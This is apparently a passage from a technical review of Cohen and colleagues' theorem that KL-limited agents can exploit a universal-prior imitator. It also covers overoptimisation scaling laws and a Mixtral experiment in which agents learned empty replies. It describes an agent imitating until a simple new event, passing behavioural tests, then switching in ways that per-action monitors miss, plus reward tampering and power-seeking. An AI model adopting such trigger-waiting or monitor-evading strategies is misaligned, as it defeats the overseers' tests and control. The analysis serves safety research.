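The 2024 preprint gives the bound as Δ/log 2, whereas the proof gives Δ·ln 2 nats. The two agree if the logarithm is base 2, because the printed formula then gives Δ bits. If the logarithm is natural, the formula gives 1.44Δ nats, about twice the 0.69Δ nats that the proof supports. Readers may well assume natural logarithms, because Cohen and colleagues use nats in their experiments. The larger upper bound is still true, but it overstates how much divergence the agent needs.

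### Waiting for something new

The theorem also affects how an agent with a lifetime KL budget should behave before the unprecedented event E. Cohen and colleagues point out that when the reward does not require urgent action, the agent can imitate the reference policy until E occurs and then start optimising. By the chain rule, its total divergence is the divergence before E plus the expected divergence after it. Imitation adds nothing to the first term, so the agent still has its full budget when E occurs.

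An agent that follows this strategy would pass any behavioural test before the event, because until then it gives every action the same probability as the imitator does. A low running total of KL divergence would not be reassuring, because the strategy keeps that total low.

The agent doesn't strictly have to wait, because every step brings an unprecedented event. At step t, the history is t steps long for the first time. This event is about as complex as the number t, so at a typical step near the trillionth it adds about 50 bits to Δ. The number 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, has a much shorter description, because a program need only store the exponent 40, which takes about 10 bits, and a short instruction to raise 2 to that power. Waiting for step 2⁴⁰ instead of switching at once would reduce Δ by roughly 40 bits, or 28 nats.

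The event can also be of a kind that has happened before. Ebtekar and Cohen show that a program can single out the nth occurrence of an event with about K(E) + K(n) bits. In the example with only two models of the payments staff, one recorded refusal during an outage ruled out the lax model. The universal prior also contains a model in which the staff refuse transfers during the first 49 outages and approve them from the 50th onwards. Forty-nine recorded refusals don't rule out that model, which is about 11 bits longer than the original lax model, plus a constant. The agent could switch at the 50th outage with about 7 more nats than it would have needed at the first.

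Only a limited number of moments can be this easy to single out. Ebtekar and Cohen define the stopping probability of a moment as the chance that a universal computer, running a random program and reading the history as it unfolds, halts at exactly that moment. These probabilities add up to less than 1 over any one history, so fewer than a thousand moments can have a stopping probability of one in a thousand or more, though the agent needs only one.

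### Why the switch happens only once

The imitator updates on the agent's own actions as if the demonstrators had taken them, as with the repeated transfers in the payments example. Each time the twins predict an action better than other programs do, their posterior weight rises, until continuing to optimise adds almost no KL divergence.

This happens faster when the other programs give the agent's actions lower probabilities. Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, the twins predict each of the agent's actions with certainty, and the other programs give each action a probability of 1/1,024. Every action then multiplies the twins' odds by 1,024, so after 100 actions the twins have about as much weight as all the other programs combined. Each of those 100 actions adds about 6.9 nats of divergence, but all later actions together add less than 0.7 nats, even if there are a billion of them.

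If the other programs give each action a probability of one half, the transition instead takes about 1,000 actions at 0.69 nats each. The total is the same, but the transition would be harder to detect with a monitor that checks each action separately.

### How simple the next new event is

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that more training data does little to protect the designers, even though it could leave fewer simple events for the agent to wait for. In any environment, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly with the number of steps t than any computable function that tends to infinity. It eventually falls below log t, and even below log log t.

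Cohen and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Zvonkin and Levin published in 1970, using only the events in which the history reaches a given length. There is also a short direct proof. Let f be any computable function that takes whole-number values, never decreases, and tends to infinity. Suppose f(t) = n at the current step t, and let T be the first step at which f exceeds n. Since f never decreases, T is later than t. A program can find T from n alone by computing f(1), f(2) and so on until the result exceeds n. So T has a description of about log₂n + 2·log₂log₂n bits, plus a constant for the program that computes f. For large enough n, this total is less than n, so at least one future event is simpler than f(t).

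For example, let f(t) be the number of binary digits in t. From about 550 billion steps to 1.1 trillion, t has 40 binary digits. The first number with 41 digits is 2⁴⁰, so "the step count reaches 2⁴⁰" is a simple event that is still in the future throughout that period. After it has passed, the agent could wait for 2⁶⁴, and then for a tower of five 2s. This tower equals 2 to the power of 65,536, which has nearly 20,000 decimal digits but can be described in one line of code.

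Such distant steps would be useless to an agent whose final step comes much earlier. The proposition uses only step numbers because every environment has them. A real environment would also contain other kinds of simple events, on shorter timescales, such as the first message dated in a new year.

The amount of data also affects the bound through v·ξ(h), because a longer history usually has a smaller probability, and specifying a smaller number can take more bits. The effect is logarithmic, so increasing the demonstrators' record from a trillion bits to a thousand trillion adds only about 11 bits, or 7 nats, to that term. If the agent switches at an arbitrary step instead of waiting for a simple one, a history with a thousand times as many steps adds about the same amount again. A thousandfold increase in data therefore raises the upper bound on the divergence the agent needs by less than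 15 nats, apart from any change in the available events.

The imitator can become very accurate while this uncertainty remains. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound for an event that never happens in the true environment. At each step, a Bayesian predictor gives some probability to the event happening next. The expected sum of these probabilities over all time is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true environment. Since the sum is finite, nearly all of the probabilities must be tiny over a long enough period. But Ebtekar and Cohen also cite a result by Cohen and Hutter that, with Solomonoff's prior, the predictor's confidence that the event will never happen can grow more slowly than any computable function. Similarly, an imitator could predict the payments staff's next action almost perfectly and still assign some probability to a change in their behaviour at some later event.

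### An illustration with a Δ of 1,000 bits

Nobody has measured Δ for a real agent, so 1,000 bits is only an illustrative value. It equals 693 nats (1,000 × 0.693). Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats per response adds up to about the same amount over 69 responses. If a designer set a lifetime budget equal to that target summed over 70 responses, the agent could optimise almost freely from the first suitable event until the end of its life. Averaged over a million responses, 693 nats is about 0.0007 nats per response.

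If the limit applies to each response separately, the agent can't carry any unused part of it over to later responses. That would rule out a switch that needed hundreds of nats in one response, but not the gradual switch described above if each response contained one action, because no action there added more than about 6.9 nats. The gradual switch would also require the earlier responses to stay in the history. If every conversation began with a blank history, the imitator would not have updated on the agent's earlier behaviour, and the agent would need to make the switch again each time.

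With a budget below 693 nats, the agent can still choose at random, when E occurs, between optimising and continuing to imitate. If it optimises with probability q, its KL divergence is at most 693q nats, so a total budget of 69 nats allows it to optimise about 10% of the time, and one of 10 nats about 1.4% of the time.

Under a KL penalty, the agent gains by switching from imitation to optimising if it expects the switch to bring in more than 693β in extra reward. With β at 0.1, the penalty for switching is about 69 units of reward. If rewards add up over time and optimising brings in 0.01 more per step than imitation does, switching is worthwhile when more than about 6,930 steps remain. Raising β tenfold would only make the required horizon ten times as long.

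## The theorem's assumptions and the objections to them

The universal-prior theorem concerns program lengths and probabilities, and it says nothing about danger by itself. Cohen and colleagues turn it into a safety argument with six premises:

1. A policy that earns nearly the maximum reward is dangerous.
2. Some policy of that kind has a short description.
3. The reference policy is a Bayesian imitator with the universal prior.
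4. Events that are simple to describe keep happening for the first time.
5. The KL budget covers the agent's whole lifetime and is larger than Δ·ln 2 nats.
6. The agent can find a policy at least as good as the one in the proof.

Together these imply that the agent will eventually act dangerously without exceeding its budget, however careful the demonstrators were.

### The danger of near-maximal reward

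Cohen and colleagues assume a setting in which any policy whose value is within some small distance of the best achievable is unacceptably risky. They cite three papers to argue that this is plausible.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person and an agent in a world with limited resources. The person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's proxy reward depends on only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete proxy indefinitely drives the person's utility arbitrarily low.

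For example, suppose the payments company has ten staff hours a day to divide between processing transfers and checking them for fraud, and its true utility is ln(hours processing) + ln(hours checking). An even split gives a utility of 3.22. An agent that earns reward only for processing moves hours away from checking. At 99% of the maximum reward, checking gets 0.1 hours and utility is −0.01. At 99.9%, checking gets 0.01 hours and utility is −2.3. Utility falls without limit as the agent approaches the maximum reward.

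The theorem allows v to be any value below V*, so the agent can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. Moving from 99% to 99.9% of the maximum takes about 3.3 more bits (2.3 nats) of precision in the target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that outcomes improve if the reward can refer to the full state of the world, or if the person can update the proxy over time. The theorem leaves out the second remedy because the agent's U is fixed until its final step. In practice, developers do revise rewards, unless the agent has prevented them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among works on limiting optimisation power to protect against bad rewards, which is also the purpose of a KL limit.

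*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, certain symmetries make it optimal under most reward functions to keep a range of options available. For example, suppose an agent can either let people switch it off or stay on and settle in one of nine other end states. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten end states, nine in ten give the highest reward to a state that the agent can reach only by staying on.

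"Most" in the theorem means at least half of the arrangements of any given reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three-quarters for one small environment. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. But designers do not pick reward functions at random, and some ways of keeping options open, such as charging a battery, are harmless. The original theory also covers only optimal policies, though Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends it to learned ones.

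*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers what an agent can learn about its goal from rewards. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent might conclude that its goal is a satisfactory world, or that its goal is receiving the reward signal, and no observation can refute the second conclusion. An agent that acts on the second conclusion has an incentive to take control of the signal. To protect that control over the long term, it would have to deal with anyone who might interfere. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

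That conclusion depends on several assumptions. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists six, and describes an agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment. One assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people can. The agent must also have actions available that let it take control of the signal. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen's thesis, says only that advanced agents would "likely" have the incentive and the ability to do so.

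The danger is therefore most plausible for agents with long horizons, many possible actions and a reward they can influence, and much less plausible for a model rewarded for the tone of a 24-token story continuation. Designers who think the highest-reward policy is harmless in their setting can reject the premise, but then they don't need a KL limit to protect against that policy.

### Whether good policies are simple

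In the theorem's formal setting, the agent's observations can include its rewards, so U only has to add them up and K(U) is tiny. A language model's reward often comes from a separate reward model whose scores the language model doesn't see while it writes. U is then a function of the text, and the obvious program for it contains all the reward model's parameters. Seven billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits, or about 78 billion nats, and a bound that large would be useless.

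A variant of the proof avoids this difficulty. Instead of searching for a good policy after the event E, each twin can contain one fixed policy ρ and follow that. The same steps then give

KL(ρ‖ξ) ≤ (d′ + K(ρ) + K(E))·ln 2,

where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program for ρ and d′ is another constant. Neither the reward function nor the search target appears in this bound. Any simple policy that happens to score well is therefore within reach of a modest budget, even if the reward function is enormous. A policy that writes "the" over and over, like the one Kwa and colleagues trained, is an obvious candidate.

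The variant doesn't show that any simple policy comes close to the maximum. For some reward functions, every policy with a short program might score poorly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, in which a language model learned to stay silent, doesn't test the premise that some simple policy comes close. Silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward.

### How large the bound is

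Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, because it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But a small program can still correspond to a large KL divergence. If that code took 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, d would be 8,000 bits, or about 5,500 nats, which is about 550 times the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues set for a single continuation. Efficient coding would shorten the program, but nobody knows by how much.

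The choice of programming language can make d arbitrarily large. Starting from an ordinary language, one could define a new one that gives short codes to a hundred programs that model well-behaved demonstrators and makes every other program begin with the same string of a million bits. The new language can still express every program, so its prior is still universal. But the twin of any favoured program is about a million bits longer than the original. Since d has to cover every program, it must be about that large too, which adds about 693,000 nats to the theorem's bound. Another language could make d tiny by giving the twins' switching instructions a very short code.

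Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) concerns the same dependence in reward-seeking agents. Ebtekar and Cohen report that it shows an agent with a universal prior may never learn to act optimally if it believes exploring would lose too much reward. Whether such an agent avoids traps depends on its prior.

The theorem therefore does not give a number of nats for any real system. It does show that, in any one language, d does not depend on the agent's lifetime, the event or the reward. The favoured language in the example is not a practical defence, because designers who could write down a hundred reliable models of the demonstrators would hardly need to learn an imitation.

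Cohen and colleagues say that their result doesn't depend on the amount of training data, apart from the growing complexity of new events. But the third term of Δ, K(v·ξ(h)), also grows with the history, roughly as the logarithm of the history's compressed length, −log₂ξ(h). The table extends the earlier estimate for a trillion bits to other lengths, where n is the exponent in the search target and the last column again allows 8 bits for precision.

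| Compressed length of the history, in bits | Bits to store n | Whole term, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A million | 29 | 25 |
| A billion | 40 | 33 |
| A trillion | 50 | 41 |
| A thousand trillion | 61 | 48 |
| A million trillion | 72 | 55 |

These figures leave out a constant that depends on the language. The history grows a trillionfold from the first row to the last, which adds only 30 nats.

Cohen and colleagues point out that v can be chosen to make the target simpler. Rounding n to a multiple of ten saves only about 3 bits, but can lower the guaranteed value by a factor of up to 512. Patterns in the history can save more. If a short formula predicts the compressed length to within a million bits, the program needs to store only the error, which takes about 29 bits instead of 50 for a trillion-bit history.

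### Real imitators and the universal prior

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a language model is a finite network that doesn't keep a list of programs. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that Solomonoff induction still formally models extremely careful and open-minded reasoning about probabilities, so if something goes wrong even there, developers should worry about the same thing going wrong as machine learning systems become more careful and open-minded.

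This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that better prediction alone will solve the problem, but it doesn't establish how much probability a particular network gives to a particular bad action. A network can give single tokens more probability than the theorem suggests. For example, if a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens spreads just 0.1% of its probability evenly over all of them, each token has a probability of at least 3 in 100 million. An agent could then pick any token with a divergence of at most about 17 nats.

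The case for connecting neural networks to the universal prior rests on evidence that they favour simple functions. Cohen and colleagues cite talks by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who attributes networks' success on new data to an approximate preference for short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen cite three papers from 2024 and 2025 on this simplicity bias, including *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They suggest that networks may succeed by approximating Solomonoff induction well.

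The theorem requires the imitator to prefer simple functions and also to keep some probability on alternatives that the data have not ruled out. A trained network might instead settle on one simple account of the demonstrators and become overconfident. In a forum debate about imitation learning, one participant doubted that a network's implicit prior would look anything like the universal prior. Another expected learning to combine general explanations with memorised individual cases. Such a learner could be very confident in one new situation and almost indifferent between actions in another.

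Limited computing power weakens the theorem's construction further. The twins predict the agent's actions by searching for a good policy, and program length doesn't measure how long this search takes. A real network has a fixed amount of computation for each token. Suppose the agent's plan consists of expert decisions that the network can't work out, so it gives each one a 10% probability and never gets better at predicting them. Each decision then adds 2.3 nats to the divergence, and a thousand decisions add 2,300 nats. The divergence keeps growing as the agent acts, so a lifetime budget would eventually stop the plan. A network can predict simple misbehaviour such as repetition or silence much more easily, so the construction fits crude reward hacks better than long, sophisticated plans.

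In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter, who co-authored the theorem, reject six related arguments that advanced imitators of humans would cause extinction. One comes from Krueger's forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, which argues that a learner that prefers simplicity might acquire a dangerous planning process while imitating human decisions. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, but the learner might infer the same process without a time limit.

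Cohen and Hutter reply that predictors have to explain the whole dataset. They call a model "curiously cumbersome" if it predicts that people act like people in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones. But the twins in the theorem's proof are models of this kind.

The two positions are compatible because a cumbersome model has a low but nonzero weight. With a Δ of 1,000 bits, the twins' combined weight could be about 10⁻³⁰¹. An agent that sampled its actions from the imitator would then practically never follow the twins, but an agent with a KL limit of 693 nats always could. Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitators therefore doesn't apply to agents that optimise a reward within a KL limit around an imitator.

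Cohen and Hutter also say that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. A critic on another forum replied that nobody has any data on what people would do if they suddenly gained such power. If the demonstrators might behave badly in an unprecedented situation, even a perfect imitation of them would be unsafe there.

The two-way dependence between the agent and the imitator also matters. The agent incurs the KL divergence only once because the imitator treats the agent's actions as evidence about the demonstrators. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) builds a universal mixture under a different rule, which treats actions as interventions rather than evidence. With this mixture as the reference policy, the twins would gain no weight when the agent followed them. In the earlier example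 with a Δ of 1,000 bits, where ordinary programs gave each of the agent's actions a probability of 1/1,024, the divergence stayed below about 700 nats for any number of actions. Under Ortega's rule, a thousand actions would require about 6,900 nats and a million would require 6.9 million, though a single decisive act would be as easy as before. Standard language models don't follow this rule, since they treat text they have written like any other text.

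### Extrapolating behaviour and extrapolating reward

In a forum discussion of the theorem, one commenter questioned whether imitation is the main weakness. The commenter argued that a designer who can reasonably extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another participant replied that rewards may extrapolate further, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria as good even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it.

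Another reason to treat the two cases differently is that an unlikely hypothesis has little effect on an average but a large effect on a KL limit. Suppose the agent's world model allows a one-in-a-million chance that rewards work differently after an event E. With U between 0 and 1, this changes any policy's expected value by at most one millionth, so the agent's plans barely change. A one-in-a-million chance that the demonstrators would behave differently after E matters much more, because the agent can then adopt that behaviour with a divergence of only 13.8 nats.

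The commenter's objection is stronger when the event also makes rewards very uncertain. V* is only the best value according to the imitator's forecasts, so a policy that looks nearly optimal by those forecasts may earn little in reality. The agent's plan would then fail, but the agent would not necessarily be safe.

### New events in practice

Proposition 2 relies on step counts that may be too large to matter for a real agent. As more practical support, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent may also be able to cause a new event itself. If the reference policy assigns a 1% probability to an action that would cause the event, the agent can take that action with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

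A network might not treat a new event as a reason for doubt. It may not detect that a step count has reached 2⁴⁰, especially if its input contains only the most recent part of the history. It may also correctly treat the first message of a new year like any other. The theorem's imitator always assigns some probability to a change of behaviour at such moments, but nobody has established which new events have this effect on real networks.

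Designers could record how people respond to many staged surprises. A network might learn from these records that people generally handle surprises calmly, and apply this to later surprises. The universal imitator would learn the same rule but would still give weight to programs that make an exception for the next surprise, as with the payments staff's 50th outage. How much staged surprises help therefore depends on how much a real network differs from the universal imitator.

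### Lifetime budgets and separate episodes

Developers usually penalise or limit divergence within each response or conversation, not over the agent's lifetime. If each one starts with a blank history and has a budget below Δ·ln 2 nats, the agent can't make the full switch used in the proof.

The agent can still make the switch at random in some conversations. With a budget of 10 nats, it could do so in about 1.4% of them, the rate found earlier, if a suitable new event is present in each one. The budget may also allow simpler departures in every conversation, such as any habit that the reference policy shows in one conversation out of 22,000.

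Memory can also undo the separation. If an agent saves notes and reads them in its next conversation, the notes enter the reference policy's context too, and it may predict as if the demonstrators had written them. Each conversation could then make the next departure easier. Divergence also adds up over a long episode. An agent that works on one task for a million tokens, with an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, uses 10,000 nats.

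Short episodes reduce the danger of near-maximal reward, because an agent whose reward depends only on the current conversation gains less from securing control over the future than one that plans over years. Separate budgets and short horizons therefore work well together, but a developer who wants an agent to carry out long projects has to give up some of both.

A KL penalty can restrict the agent more than a KL budget does. In the formal setting, U lies between 0 and 1, so with β at 0.1 no gain in reward can outweigh the penalty for a divergence of more than 10 nats, which rules out a 693-nat switch. If rewards add up over a long enough lifetime, the penalty no longer rules out the switch.

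### From existence to training

The theorem shows that a certain policy exists, but an agent might never find it. The switch to optimising used in the proof could have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹ under the reference policy, so a learner that had to sample the whole switch before reinforcing it would in practice never learn it.

The agent doesn't need to find the specific policy constructed in the proof. The policy that earns the most reward within the same budget earns at least as much as the proof's policy, since that policy also fits within the budget. If every policy with near-maximal reward is dangerous, this optimal policy is dangerous too, even if it looks nothing like the one in the proof.

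Cohen and colleagues show in their Proposition 8 that a program can get arbitrarily close to this constrained optimum given enough time, although the time required is too long for any real computer. The program works through every possible policy, a few computing steps at a time. Its estimate of each policy's divergence can only fall, so once the estimate is below the budget, the policy stays on a list of permitted candidates. Its estimates of the candidates' values can only rise. When its time runs out, the program acts on the candidate with the highest estimated value.

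How close training gets to the optimum depends on how the agent learns. An agent that learns only from its own samples needs a series of small changes that each earn a little more reward. An agent that can plan with a model of its environment could recognise a high-reward strategy without having tried it. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent clever enough to do this. In their 2024 preprint, they judged the systems of that time too weak to show the failure exactly as the theorem describes it.

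Many trained agents will earn a reward somewhere between that of the reference policy and that of the constrained optimum. Suppose the reference policy earns 0.5 out of a possible 1, the constrained optimum earns 0.99 and the trained agent earns 0.8. The safety argument doesn't cover this agent. Its reward might come from competent, honest work or from a hack it has only partly learned to exploit, and we would have to look at what it does to find out which.

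## Evidence from language models trained under KL limits

When researchers train a language model on an imperfect reward, the model's true utility usually rises and then falls as it moves away from the reference policy. They have measured this overoptimisation with and without KL limits, and have recorded how an agent uses a fixed KL budget.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the best-known measurements, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

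They described the results in terms of d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the rise in gold score, R:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each set of runs, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·ln d − β, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

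The formulas also give the point at which optimisation has lost everything it gained. This is at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and e times the peak distance for reinforcement learning, or four and about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, respectively.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and its predictions were accurate when they then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

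Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and in reinforcement learning α stayed almost the same. With α fixed, a small drop in β can make the gold score peak much later and higher. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain to 3.1. The amount of training data also mattered, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

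Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one with 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. They tried only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. A KL limit chosen from best-of-n experiments would therefore stop reinforcement learning too early, and one chosen from reinforcement learning would let best-of-n go well past its peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

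### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Whatever the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping an unpenalised run early.

At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy score than the unpenalised runs. This is expected, because the optimal policy under the penalty has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the additional proxy reward was error. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

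They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has its own implicit KL penalty on rapid changes. They did not know why this penalty appeared to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit one.

Another way to limit overoptimisation is to collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total gain is

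R = k·(d/k)·(α − β·ln(d/k)) = d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k).

Compared with a single round over the same distance, this adds βd·ln k and makes the peak k times as high and k times as far away. No real system could keep improving this way for ever, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when k is large or the rounds are very short.

High scores may also be easier to get from a gold model than from a person, because the gold model has the same kind of network as the proxies and could share some of their mistakes. The experiment leaves out labelling errors, such as people choosing an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

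### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. At the optimum under a KL penalty, β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals the reward up to a constant. DPO treats this quantity as an implicit reward and raises it for answers people preferred relative to those they rejected. Researchers call DPO and similar methods direct alignment algorithms.

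In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms overoptimise too. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With the loosest KL limits, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

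Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data confirm that performance rises and then falls, but they do not favour either of these two better-fitting formulas.

The cause may differ from that in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the loss in these methods depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, one person prefers the first, and another prefers the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the trained model also gives them equal probability. A model that writes each answer half the time reaches this minimum, and so does one that writes each 1% of the time and a third answer, absent from the data,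 98% of the time. In a small artificial task, all three methods did give substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The β in DPO therefore doesn't enforce a KL limit on everything the model might write.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well the length of a summary alone predicted its implicit reward. Length was a better predictor for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and a better predictor at small KL budgets for models of every size. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to depart from its reference, relies more on simple features. Adding a correction for length changed the balance between win rate and divergence but did not stop overoptimisation.

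### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a KL-regularised agent would exploit an imitator in the way their theorem suggests. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies. The same model was also the teacher's reference policy.

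After each reply from the student, a separate sentiment classifier gave the reply a score between 0 and 1, which the teacher received as a reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The agent took as input Mixtral's internal activations and the fraction of the episode remaining, and learned to adjust Mixtral's probabilities for the next token.

Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty had no noticeable effect, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn at all. They therefore gave the agent a KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the agent chose what fraction of its remaining budget to use, and a search found the mixture of its preferred probabilities and Mixtral's that gave the chosen divergence. They raised the budget gradually from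 zero to its final value over the first 3 million training steps.

They trained three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four as insufficiently optimised because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents with 20 nats learned to leave the teacher's turns empty, and the student soon did the same. The classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. A cheerful reply earns more, but empty exchanges take very few tokens, so many more of them fit into an episode. For example, if an empty exchange took 8 tokens and a cheerful one took 40, empty exchanges would earn about 16 over an episode and cheerful ones at most about 6. The agents also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which left room for even more replies.

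Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, which Mixtral was unlikely to produce. Once those were in the conversation, Mixtral also predicted empty replies, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. The agents limited to 10 nats could not guarantee empty replies or change the spacing within that limit. They used almost all of their KL budget trying to establish the same pattern, with moderate success.

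Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and continued training with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the 10-nat agents left about the same fraction of their replies empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger fraction empty. This is direct evidence that a low average divergence is a poor safeguard. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as 10 nats over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, but it allowed the agent to switch to empty replies much more reliably.

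GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, choosing which teacher behaved better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| Mixtral v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

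The 95% margins are 2 to 5 percentage points, which corresponds to about 300 comparisons per figure. The differences are far too large to be chance variation between transcripts, but there were only three agents at each budget, so the results provide less evidence about how much training runs vary.

The experiment supports the step of the theory in which an agent permanently adopts a simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns low probability, with only limited divergence. Cohen and colleagues say it does not test their claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

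The conversation also contained no unprecedented event. No complex behaviour earned the same reward as silence, so it is hard to tell how much the agents chose silence for its simplicity rather than its reward. Mixtral's reaction could also come simply from a tendency to repeat patterns in its context, which would make further silence likely even if the network did nothing resembling Bayesian inference about the demonstrators.

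Cohen and colleagues also argue that the 10-nat agents had moved further from real conversations than from Mixtral. A policy within 10 nats of the real conversations could always produce a behaviour only if at least one in 22,000 real conversations contained it. They find it implausible that so many teachers in the training data would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess about the data, and it has to be stronger than they suggest, because the 10-nat agents did not always produce the behaviour. By the two-outcome formula, a policy that produces it in half of its conversations could be within 10 nats even if only one real conversation in two billion contained it.

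### What the penalty in the code penalises

The Mixtral experiment calculated the divergence at each step exactly, over all 32,000 possible tokens. Most training code estimates it from the tokens the model sampled. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of using these estimates give the wrong gradient, so training moves the model's parameters in a direction that doesn't reduce the intended penalty.

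For a token that the policy π has written, let ρ be its probability under π₀ divided by its probability under π. The two usual estimators are

K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

In the two-action example from the first section, π₀ chooses A 90% of the time and π chooses each action half the time. K1 is −0.59 for A and 1.61 for B, while K3 is 0.21 for A and 0.81 for B. Both average 0.51 nats, the correct KL divergence. Developers often prefer K3 because it varies less between samples.

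The problem arises when developers train a policy to reduce the average. Changing the policy alters both the estimate for each token and how often the policy writes that token. Programs that add the estimator to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, account for only the first effect, while programs that subtract it from the reward account for only the second.

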